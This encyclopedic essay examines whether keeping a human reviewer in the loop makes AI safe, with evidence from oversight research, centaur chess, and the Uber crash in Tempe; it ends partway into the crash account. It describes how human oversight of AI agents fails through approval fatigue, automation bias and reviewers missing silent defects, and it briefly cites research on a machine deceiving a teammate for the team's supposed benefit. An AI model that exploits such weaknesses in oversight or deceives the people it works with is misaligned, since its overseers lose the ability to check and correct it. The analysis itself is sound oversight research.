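# Whether keeping a human in the loop makes AI safe, and the idea of human-machine symbiosis

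## What a human in the loop is supposed to guarantee

A human in the loop is a person who must approve or make an automated system's decision before it takes effect. The phrase began in engineering. People now use it about weapons, medical software, welfare offices and programs that write code, wherever someone hands decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) and wants a safeguard in case it goes wrong. Lawmakers have adopted the idea too, most prominently in the human oversight article of the European Union's AI Act. The idea is often paired with symbiosis, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 term for a close working partnership between a person and a computer that does better than either alone. Many people who want a human in the loop also expect such a partnership to stay good for both sides.

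Both ideas are easy to agree with but vague. "A person checks it, so it is safe" can mean that nothing harmful will get through, or only that somewhat less will. "Symbiosis" can refer to a hope, a measurement or a prediction. The evidence bears differently on each of these meanings.

### In, on and out of the loop

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, gave an early classification of weapons by human involvement. A weapon with a human in the loop fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects targets and fires without any human input.

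The same distinctions apply to ordinary software. A doctor who asks an AI system for possible diagnoses and then decides on one is in the loop, an example that Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *The Governance Framework for AI* takes from Singapore's guidance for companies. A driver using satellite navigation is on the loop, because the device plans the route without the driver's approval but the driver can ignore it. (*Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), from Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, calls this "over the loop".) An online shop's recommendation engine has nobody in or on the loop. The regulator considers that acceptable because a bad recommendation does little damage and the customer can decline it. Machine learning researchers also use "human in the loop" for people who label data or rate outputs to train a system, which is a different job from guarding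 against harm.

From here on, "reviewer" means the person in or on the loop, whatever the job title.

These labels describe the reviewer's position without specifying what the reviewer can do there. The operator of the C-RAM, an American gun system used against incoming rockets and mortar shells, has a veto but only half a second to use it, according to the military analyst Peter W. Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quotes. Human Rights Watch therefore counted a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a human on the loop, if the supervision was too limited to matter. By contrast, Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of nuclear attack to be a malfunction, had 30 minutes, as Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen point out in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021). They complain that policymakers' adoption of "on the loop" moved people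 further from the systems while sounding as reassuring as the older phrase, "in the loop".

### The argument, and two strengths of its conclusion

People rarely write out the reasoning behind the safeguard. In full it goes roughly like this:

1. Every consequential action of the system reaches a person before it takes effect.
2. The person can tell harmful actions from harmless ones.
3. The person has the time, the power and the will to refuse.
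4. Therefore no harmful action takes effect.

This argument needs a small repair, because premises 2 and 3 describe abilities and the conclusion follows only if the person uses them every time. Premise 1 also depends on a judgement, since somebody has to decide beforehand which actions are consequential, and that can be hard to see at the moment of approval. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) imagine a child who asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. The chatbot suggests taking a bowl. A reviewer would approve that message because nothing in it is wrong, but the child then picks a metal bowl and puts it in the microwave.

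The strong version of the argument is that harmful actions do not get through when a person is in the loop. Bajcsy and Fisac give an idea of what guaranteeing this would require. They define safety as the continued satisfaction of a person's critical needs at all times, and they want the AI system to maintain it under any conceivable human behaviour, including suitably pessimistic cases. Conceivable behaviour includes a tired reviewer clicking "approve", so an arrangement that is safe only while its reviewer stays alert does not meet their standard.

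The weak claim is that a reviewer makes harm rarer or less severe. Most researchers who study oversight hold something like this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) measures the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and treats oversight as one safeguard among several. The strong claim survives mainly as an expectation among buyers and users. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes it as the belief that operators will inevitably detect and deal with any anomaly, and lists the assumptions behind it as flawed.

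The weak claim compares one system with and without a reviewer, so it can miss the effects of promising a reviewer. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. That alone would not refute the weak claim, because an unreliable reviewer still stops some errors. But the paper also argues that policies that assume effective oversight create a false sense of security and make it easier to adopt poor systems. The promise of a reviewer may get a worse system into use or, as EDPS fears, persuade a company to skip some testing.

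### What the reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that oversight exists to reduce risk. It defines a reviewer as effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the reviewer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard the ranking. A "pseudo-option" does not count, such as a broken stop button or a workplace where the reviewer's objections are ignored by default. EDPS gives the example of Poland's employment offices, where advisers came close to having only a pseudo-option between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different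 levels of help. Advisers had formal authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not everything, about the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are possible and what each would do. Gaube and colleagues set three conditions for this: the relevant information has to be available, the reviewer has to notice it, and the reviewer has to interpret it correctly. A log file that nobody can read in time meets only the first condition. Knowledge and power also seem to affect each other, at least in how people experience the role. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that in an experiment with a simulated drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves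 and the crash than participants who had one.

Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the reviewer's ability to decide on any of the available courses of action and then carry it out. A reviewer can lose this ability through lack of sleep or because of the job itself. Their example is monitoring a fleet of automated vehicles when so little happens that a normal person, however carefully hired, cannot help drifting off.

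The reviewer must also have fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk with due regard for the other interests at stake. An extreme failure would be a racist who oversees university admissions and overrules the system when it ranks people of colour highly. Institutional pressure is probably a more common problem. Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices, staff formally had to validate the notices. According to EDPS, many processed them without proper review because management had set volume targets. The same document describes experiments on hiring and lending that the European Commission's research centre ran with 1,400 professionals, only some of whom received an AI system's recommendations. Those who did were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and employees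 tended to put their company's interests first.

On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A reviewer who lacks power, knowledge or self-control is therefore neither effective nor morally responsible for the harm, which is uncomfortable for anyone who appoints a reviewer in order to have someone to blame.

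The four conditions cover premises 2 and 3 more fully than premise 1. A reviewer knows nothing about an action that never reaches them, so such cases could fall under epistemic access. They are better treated separately, because the designer usually decides what goes to the reviewer. Sterz and her co-authors also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. Their account can support the weak claim but was not meant to establish the strong one.

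### A simple count

Two numbers capture most of what matters. Coverage is the share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer before they take effect. The detection rate is the share of those that the reviewer stops. If the system proposes H harmful actions, then

harm that passes = H × (1 − coverage × detection rate)

Suppose a company lets an AI system handle 1,000 payments a day, and 20 of them are harmful, for example because the invoice is fraudulent. With a coverage of 0.9, 18 of the 20 reach the reviewer. With a detection rate of 0.5, the reviewer stops 9 of those and approves the other 9. The 2 that never reached the reviewer also go through, so 11 harmful payments are made in total. The reviewer has cut the harm by 45 per cent, which is worthwhile but far from a guarantee. The strong claim holds only if coverage and detection rate both equal 1, or if H is zero.

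Because the two numbers are multiplied, the result can't exceed the smaller one. Perfect coverage with the same reviewer would still let 10 payments through. Raising the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.6 would stop 1.8 more on average. Companies still find coverage easier to promise, because they can write "a person approves every payment" into a policy, whereas they have to measure the detection rate.

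In a recent programming study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that carries out many steps by itself. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which violated a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants were warned that these checks covered only basic functions. They decided when to hand over the code, so a human had the chance to review all of it. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, a detection rate of about 0.39. At that rate, about 12 of 20 harmful actions would pass.

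Participants' confidence did not help distinguish the defects they caught from the ones they missed. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not.

The figure of 0.39 may not hold in other settings, because the defects were planted, the participants were mostly of intermediate skill, and defective code differs from a harmful payment. The experiment may also overstate how well reviewers do. The agent's first attempt was wrong in two tasks out of three, while real reviewers may see hundreds of sound decisions before a bad one. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure rests on six people,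 so it is only weak evidence that correct work makes reviewers less likely to catch the next defect. It is, however, consistent with decades of research on automation.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. The paper uses this comparison to show how much human work oversight takes. It also suggests that a good average score is a poor guide to how much review a system will need.

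The count leaves out the damage a reviewer does by refusing harmless payments. If coverage is the same for the 980 harmless payments in the example, 882 of them reach the reviewer. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 2 per cent of these, about 18 fail each day, twice the number of fraudulent payments stopped. Whether the reviewer is a net benefit then depends on what a late payment costs compared with a fraudulent one. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the task as signal detection, the theory of picking out a signal from noise. In this theory, a reviewer who becomes more suspicious catches more bad outputs but also rejects more good ones. To do better at both, the reviewer has to get better at telling good outputs from bad. Sterz and colleagues note that people overrule sound outputs when they trust the system too little or themselves too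 much.

### What changes as the system improves

Capability here means how well, how fast and over how wide a range of tasks an AI system performs. More capability can raise or lower every part of the count, so it does not always make the reviewer's job easier.

| Part of the count | How more capability can reduce harm | How more capability can increase harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions proposed (H) | Fewer errors per action | Far more actions, in more areas |
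| Coverage | The system flags its doubtful cases for review | Actions come too fast or in too great a number to review |
| Detection rate | Better explanations and automatic pre-checks | Subtler errors; a reviewer out of practice or no longer attentive |
| Damage per action that passes | Earlier warning and easier repair | People entrust the system with larger stakes |

If the payment system's error rate falls from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent and the company still makes 1,000 payments a day, 4 are harmful and about 2 get past the reviewer. But a company with a better system may well use it more. At 10,000 payments a day, 40 are harmful. A reviewer who can still check only 900, chosen at random, has a coverage of 0.09, and about 38 harmful payments get through. If the software can pick out suspicious payments so well that half of the harmful ones are among the 900, the number falls to 30. The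 rate of harm per payment is lower than before in all three cases. But at 10,000 payments a day, the total harm is much higher than before, even when the software selects the payments for review, and the reviewer stops a smaller share of the harmful ones.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the conditions that weaken human oversight are outweighing those that support it. Agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and users who face repeated approval requests stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Reliable agents also encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong and to miss what it fails to flag. Over longer periods, people can suffer deskilling, the loss of unaided ability once a machine has taken over the practice that maintained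 it. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from users' own reports, so it supports the direction of these effects better than their size.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues offers some evidence on both sides. It found no link between experience with AI agents and success at catching defects, so exposure alone did not seem to help. But participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the next three, and their detection rate rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. Feedback may have been the reason, though the study had no comparison group without it. In most workplaces, though, reviewers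 seldom learn what they missed.

A more radical objection is that better alignment, meaning a closer match between an AI system's goals and what the people it affects want, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated the advances this assumes. In terms of the count, the objection amounts to a forecast that H will approach zero. If it does, the system will be safe, but the reviewer will have had little to do with it. Even today, a long run without accidents may come from a small H, and the organisation may mistakenly credit the person who signs the approvals.

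### Three readings of symbiosis

Symbiosis bears on the question of why a human reviewer should be expected to catch an AI's mistakes. The word has at least three meanings, and each needs different evidence.

As a design goal, symbiosis means that engineers should build systems in which people and computers each do what they do well. Critics can ask whether this goal is attainable and whether the money would be better spent on making the machine work alone, but they can't refute it by showing that a current system falls short.

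As a claim about present performance, "humans and AI work best together" means that person and machine together do better today than the better of the two alone. Researchers call this synergy, and whether it occurs is an empirical question. The EDPS lists "Systems combining human and machine work better" among its flawed assumptions and points to the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers expected automatic stabiliser control to handle routine situations and pilots to handle unusual ones. Pilots who had little training on the system and little insight into it struggled to override it, and two aircraft crashed. Sterz and colleagues, however, describe a method that raised accuracy on certain tasks. The machine produces a set of answers that very probably contains the right one. If the set has one member, the machine decides; if it has several, a person chooses among them. The claim is therefore true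 of some combinations and false of others, and is too general to test unless the combination is specified.

As a forecast, symbiosis means that the partnership will last and that each side will remain better off than it would be alone. Biologists call such a relationship mutualism. Synergy today is weak evidence that the benefits will last, because the machine's abilities are changing much faster than the person's.

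People who believe in human review also tend to believe in human-machine symbiosis, because a reviewer is useful only if the person still adds something. The person can do so even as the worse judge. Suppose a machine decides 100 loan applications and gets 10 wrong, while a clerk working alone would get 20 wrong. If the clerk's 20 errors include all 10 of the machine's, the clerk can't correct any of them. If the errors don't overlap, the clerk could in principle correct all 10. This condition, in which the person and the machine err on different items, is called complementarity. It makes a useful check possible but doesn't ensure one, because the clerk could also overturn 20 correct decisions and can't tell from the lists when to defer to the machine.

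Oversight can also be useful without synergy. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding roles: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and reaching a joint performance above either party's own. A person who can halt a runaway payment system is useful even if he or she could not judge the payments any better. But the usefulness of a reviewer who approves decisions one at a time depends on how much the reviewer's errors overlap with the machine's. If the machine improves until it gets wrong only applications that the clerk would also get wrong, the clerk's detection rate is zero, even though coverage is still 100 per cent.

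## Licklider's man-computer symbiosis and its test in chess

Licklider thought people and computers would make good partners because they were good at different things, but he did not expect the partnership to last for ever. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) sets out what each side should do and concedes that machines may one day do the thinking alone. (The copyright line of a memorial reprint, *In Memoriam*, confirms the 1960 date, which is sometimes wrongly given as 1962.) Chess is a good test of the idea because every game has a result, players have teamed up with programs in competition since 1998, and the programs have since become far stronger than any person.

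### The fig tree and the wasp

Licklider took the word symbiosis from biology. His example is a fig tree pollinated by only one insect, a small wasp whose larva lives and feeds inside the tree's ovary. The tree needs the wasp to reproduce, and the wasp needs the tree for food. The comparison fits computers badly in one respect, because a computer in 1960 would not have been harmed by losing its operator. The essay is about how the partnership would help human thinking, so it supports symbiosis as a design goal better than it supports mutualism, in which both sides gain.

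Licklider excluded tools that extend the arm or the eye from symbiosis, because they leave all the initiative with the person and so involve only one "organism". He also excluded large control systems whose designers had tried to automate everything and had left the operators with whatever proved infeasible to automate. He called these systems "semi-automatic" and thought the people in them were there more to help than to be helped. Many of today's reviewers are in that position, such as someone who approves payments because the company does not yet trust its AI system to make them unaided.

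Licklider's evidence that a closer partnership would help came from studying himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. Once, he wanted to compare six sets of results on how well listeners understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours making the figures comparable. He then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose which problems to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

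If a machine had taken over the 85 per cent and needed no time for it, Licklider could have done six to seven times as much thinking in the same hours. He admitted that his sample was inadequate, so the 85 per cent can't be generalised. His argument depends only on a good part of technical thinking being preparation that a machine can do, which is much easier to believe.

In Licklider's division of labour, people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results. They also handle cases the program has no routine for and very improbable situations, which matter because many small probabilities can add up to a large one. The computer turns hypotheses into testable models, runs simulations, retrieves information and does the other routine work between decisions. It may also evaluate courses of action or recognise patterns, but it has "a clearly secondary status"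 in those areas. This division followed from what machines could do at the time. They were fast and accurate but lacked the flexibility of people, who were slower and made more errors.

Licklider wanted people and computers to work together on problems that nobody could fully state in advance, and on decisions that could not wait. He gave the example of a commander whose battle would be over before the computer's answer arrived. The commander formulates a problem today, sees a programmer tomorrow, and next week receives a 20-foot sheet of numbers suggesting a tactic to explore by simulation.

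Readers who cite the essay in support of a lasting partnership tend to leave out Licklider's forecast that symbiosis was probably not the ultimate arrangement. He conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration [thinking] to machines alone", but expected "a fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. Licklider calculated that this left about five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He also wrote that people would set the goals, but qualified this with "at least in the early years".

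Licklider thought language might be the most serious obstacle to symbiosis, because people give each other goals but had to give computers every step. Coding agents now accept goals in plain English. The close partnership he wanted has therefore become practical, but machines are now also taking on work he had reserved for people, such as forming hypotheses.

### From augmentation to "symbiotic AI"

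Two years after Licklider, the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed a programme for "augmenting human intellect". Tong (2026) explains in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* that Engelbart's unit of design was a trained person together with their language, tools and methods, all of which had to develop together. The tools would amplify the person's intelligence, so this line of work is called intelligence amplification. Engelbart's 1968 demonstration included the mouse, hypertext and real-time text editing. Tong contrasts Engelbart's tools with Licklider's computer, which Tong describes as a co-equal partner. Licklider did compare working with a computer to working with a colleague, but he gave the computer a clearly secondary status, so the two men were probably closer than the contrast suggests.

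The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman continued Engelbart's approach under the name of human-centred AI. According to Tong, Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate scales, so that more of one need not mean less of the other, and wants systems that are high on both. A modern digital camera, for example, measures the light and steadies the image by itself, while the photographer keeps fine and immediate control over the picture. Shneiderman would rather designers built such "supertools" than artificial teammates, partly because responsibility is clearer with a tool. The camera is a favourable example, though, because a photographer can see at once that a picture has gone wrong. High control is harder to achieve when the system automates a judgement that the user cannot check.

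Recent frameworks for "symbiotic AI" require more of the system's conduct. Calvano, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence*, define it as a continuing collaboration that augments both sides without hampering human autonomy or the AI's performance. They derive four principles from 58 publications:

- transparency, so that people can understand an output and the reasons for it;
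- fairness, which covers accurate information as well as non-discrimination;
- a suitable level of automation, with a person in the loop or on it;
- protection of privacy, safety and security.

These demands are sensible, but a system could satisfy all four without the person in it improving the decisions. This may be because Calvano and colleagues used all five of their database queries to search for work on the EU AI Act. Only one of the 762 results came from the query about symbiotic AI. The principles are therefore largely what writers on the Act want from any AI system.

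Other proposals pay more attention to how the relationship develops. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2026) recommends that organisations keep adjusting their technology and working practices to each other, with people and AI learning from one another. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proposes that AI should remove repetitive burdens while strengthening human judgement, and lists reversibility among its design principles. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) goes further and proposes replacing human supervisory control with "co-regulation" between person and machine. It responds to the objection that real coordination needs partners who adapt at comparable speeds by arguing that this standard comes from coordination between humans and is wrong for humans and AI. That argument may justify calling the relationship symbiosis,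 but it does not help the slower partner keep up.

### Advanced Chess and the freestyle tournaments

In 1985 Garry Kasparov, who became world chess champion that year, played 32 chess computers at the same time and won every game. In 1996 he narrowly beat IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, and in 1997 he lost the rematch. In a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, Kasparov recalls noticing that computers were strong where humans were weak, and weak where humans were strong. Licklider had counted on this complementarity, and it gave Kasparov the idea of having humans and computers play as partners.

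Kasparov tried this "Advanced Chess" against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each player had a PC with the chess software of his choice and a database of a few million games. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier in rapid games without computers. He attributed the closer result to the software protecting both players from tactical blunders, which cancelled his advantage in calculation and left more room for strategy. He also found the games far from perfect, because the clock gave the players little time to consult their machines. Polhill (1998), in *Chess*, a newspaper column, called the match "an utterly futile exercise". He thought the only decent chess came in the five-minute play-off, which Kasparov won and in which neither man had time to use his laptop.

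Six games are too few to show much, and even many more games in this format could not have shown synergy, because no computer played alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a review of recent chess research, distinguishes synergy from the gain from assistance, which is the team's performance minus that of the person alone. Suppose that against the same opponents a person scores 40 points, an engine (a chess-playing program) scores 90 and the two together score 80. The person gains 40 points from the assistance, but may not notice that the engine alone scored 10 points more than the team.

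A later event, the 2005 "freestyle" tournament on Playchess.com, did include computers playing alone. Anyone could enter in a team with other players or computers, and several groups of grandmasters entered with several machines each. According to Kasparov, teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers. Some of their opponents understood chess better and others had more computing power, but the amateurs were skilled at "coaching" their machines to look very deeply into positions. Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process outperformed a strong computer alone, and even a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

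*Effective Generative AI* (2024) quotes this conclusion to argue for human-machine teams, or "centaurs", in many fields, and reports that Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, advocated centaur weapons that would require human control. The conclusion is less well supported than its fame suggests. It explains the result of one tournament after the fact, and the winners may have been lucky as well as skilled. The result also leaves open whether a program could have done the coaching.

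Later tournaments give stronger evidence that the human partner is useful. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) count eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008 and report that centaur teams, in which the human made the final decisions, consistently took first place. Programs were already stronger than any person by then, and Deep Blue had beaten the world champion eleven years before the last of these tournaments. A machine can therefore be better than every person and still benefit from a human partner.

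Ciancarini and Pareschi cite research by Krakowski and colleagues on conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. It found that once strong engines contributed to the decisions, ordinary chess ability predicted success less well, and skill at selecting, configuring and tuning engines began to matter.

### When the engine is much stronger

Chess engines kept improving after the freestyle events. Kasparov wrote that by 2010 a 50-dollar home program would crush most grandmasters. In a later book, quoted in Collins's *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, he expected machines to remain better at chess for the rest of human history.

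Chess ratings make it possible to say what such a gap means. Under the standard Elo formula, if a player is rated D points below an opponent, then

expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(400/400) is 10, so the weaker player can expect 1/11, or about 0.09 per game. Over 100 games that makes about 9 points, for example from 18 draws and 82 losses. Engine rating lists put the strongest programs several hundred points above the best humans. The two scales are not strictly comparable, since engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, but the direction is not in doubt.

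The formula applies to people who play whole games alone. A partner only has to improve a move here and there, and even a much weaker player may sometimes see something that the engine has missed. Suppose that, when person and engine disagree, the person's move is the better one with probability p. Overruling the engine pays on average only if

p × gain from a good correction > (1 − p) × loss from a bad one

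A person who is right in one of 20 disagreements with the engine does better to accept all its moves, unless a good correction helps more than 19 times as much as a bad one hurts. Ciancarini and Pareschi call human intervention at this stage an "asymmetric error channel" because it has many more chances to spoil a move than to improve one. The person can avoid this problem only by knowing which of the 20 disagreements they are right about.

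Shoresh and Loewenstein measured how hard it is to find the exception, using programs for both partners. Maia, a program trained on human games to imitate a strong amateur, stood in for the person. Its partner was Leela, which had learned by playing against itself, without human games. When the two chose the same move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a "manager" picked one of the two moves. They started with a version of Leela about as strong as Maia and tested each team in 1,000 games against another engine, Stockfish.

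| Who chose the moves | Score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team, managed by a strong chess engine | up to 0.50 |
| Team, managed by a network trained on the team's own results | 0.54 |
| Team, managed by an "oracle" that simulated how each game would continue | 0.80 |

Every manager in the table achieved synergy. The engine in the third row would have scored 0.94 if it had played the games itself, but this skill helped it little as a manager, probably because it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game, when the weaker team members would. The trained network did better without being taught the rules of chess or seeing the two proposed moves. It had learned which positions each partner tended to play well. This agrees with Kasparov's point about process and with centaur players' reports that they had to know their program's strengths.

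Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia fixed and gave it stronger and stronger partners. At the smallest of three gaps, the chess engine and the trained network still produced synergy, the engine more than the network. At the two larger gaps, neither did. The oracle still found considerable room for improvement there by choosing Maia's move on rare occasions, but it could not play in a tournament because it needs to know how the opponent will reply. Maia still had good ideas, but they were too rare for any manager available during a real game to pick out. Maia is only a stand-in for a human, since it picks its moves without looking ahead, while a human centaur analyses positions together with the engine. A real person may well remain useful at a wider gap than Maia did.

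Correspondence chess gives people the most time to contribute. Players have days for a move, the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines, and the great majority of games between leading players now end in draws. These draws do not show whether the humans still matter. They could mean that the humans add nothing, that both add a little and their contributions cancel out, or that sound play leads to a draw whatever anyone adds. The occasional win is just as hard to interpret, because the winner may have had a better idea, run the engine for longer or profited from an opponent's clerical error. To find out whether humans contribute, organisers would have to enter engines without human partners in the same events, with the same computing time.

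Kasparov observed that people at first supplied the strategy while computers handled the tactics, according to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024). As the programs improved, people moved towards "quality control" and checked whether the recommended moves fitted their broader plans. They went from partners to reviewers as mistakes worth catching were becoming rare.

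### What carries over to other work

Defenders of human-machine teams can accept all this and reply that chess is an unusually bad setting for the human. Its rules never change, so the improbable situations that Licklider left to people hardly arise, and everything relevant is on the board. In a hospital, by contrast, an experienced doctor may know something about a patient that is missing from the data. *Effective Generative AI* describes a model, developed at Harvard with the Mayo Clinic, that combines experts' intuition with a machine-learning algorithm to reduce readmissions after transplants. The model reportedly outperforms both the best algorithm and the best experts, which would be synergy in the strict sense. The claim comes from the laboratory that built the model, and on average across experiments, human-AI teams have not beaten the better partner working alone. Still, one sound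 example would be enough to refute the view that the stronger partner always does best alone.

The defenders can add that people who lose lower-level work may move to higher-level work. Ciancarini and Pareschi expect human contributions to shift from choosing moves to setting objectives, selecting tools and handling exceptions. The freestyle amateurs are the best illustration, because they won by managing engines rather than by outplaying them. Whether people can keep these higher-level jobs is less certain. The manager in Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulation did roughly what the amateurs had done, and when the two partners were about equally strong, the best manager that could have played in a real game was a trained network. A machine can therefore learn to select among tools when the results are scored.

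The chess result does not carry over to setting objectives. In chess the goal is to win, and nobody has to ask what winning means. In most other work, people disagree about the goal or discover it as they go along, and a person can know what he or she wants without being the better judge of how to get it. Disagreement about goals also creates a danger that chess players do not face. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, point out that a machine able to model its partner's beliefs can mislead that partner for the benefit of the team. One of their examples is a rescuer who falsely reports that part of a building has been searched, so that a teammate will go elsewhere. They put such cases to 147 people, varying whether a robot told the lie, received it or was not involved, and opinion split into two camps, for and against. Tricking a chess player into making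 better moves would only win more games, but a rescuer may have good reasons to want the truth.

The clear result of a chess game matters as much as the shared goal. Ratings and tournaments let players find out within a few years how useful the human partner still was. A company that pairs analysts with an AI system usually has no such record, and seldom lets the system work alone for comparison. It can keep believing that the analysts contribute long after they have stopped, or dismiss them while they are still catching things that nobody counts. The chess evidence therefore supports comparing the person alone, the machine alone and both together more than it supports predicting which will do best in other fields. It also doesn't show how long human partners will stay useful in those fields. In chess, the human partner is known to have stayed useful for eleven years, but engines may have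 improved faster or slower than AI systems will elsewhere.

Chess also makes a weak reviewer look less useful than he or she would be as a safeguard, because a player who distrusts the engine's move has to play another, which is probably worse. Someone who distrusts a payment can hold it back for a day. When refusing does little harm and the possible harm from going ahead is large, overruling the machine can be worthwhile even if only one objection in 20 is correct. If wrongly delaying a payment costs 10 euros and a fraudulent payment costs 5,000, then 20 refusals, 19 of them wrong, save 5,000 euros and cost 190. A reviewer who knows less than the machine is therefore still worth having, provided that there is a safe way to stop and that objections are not so frequent that the delays outweigh the savings.

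People can also benefit from stronger machines even when they no longer improve the machines' decisions. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself the game, and taught them to four elite grandmasters. The grandmasters performed better afterwards, without a computer's help. This is close to what Engelbart wanted, but it does not make the machine safer.

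The lesson from chess that transfers most directly is that even a person who could recognise the exceptional case needs time to examine it. In León the players had little time to consult their computers, and Kasparov was disappointed with the games. Correspondence players can spend days examining a single disagreement with the engine. Outside chess, the machine or the traffic often determines how much time a person has.

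## The safety driver in an automated car

Companies that test automated cars on public roads often employ a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel, watches the road while the software drives, and takes over if something goes wrong. The safety driver is on the loop, because the car does not wait for approval, and may have only a few seconds to notice and correct a mistake. The driver seems well placed to review the software, being able to see the road as well as it can and overrule it immediately by braking or steering.

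### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had converted for automated driving hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes with one safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

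| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | None; Vasquez has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately "other" and a vehicle, either standing still or moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, outside the car's path | None |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
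| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | Emergency recognised; braking suppressed for one second |
| About 1 | Unchanged | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Unchanged | Alert sounds; plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Unchanged | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). Its sensors had detected her early enough, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's safety drivers routinely encountered such people and learned in training to expect them.

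Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. When a situation called for very hard braking, the software waited a second while it checked the hazard and the safety driver had a chance to take over. The car gave no alert when that second began. If it could still avoid the crash after the delay without exceeding its braking limit, it braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

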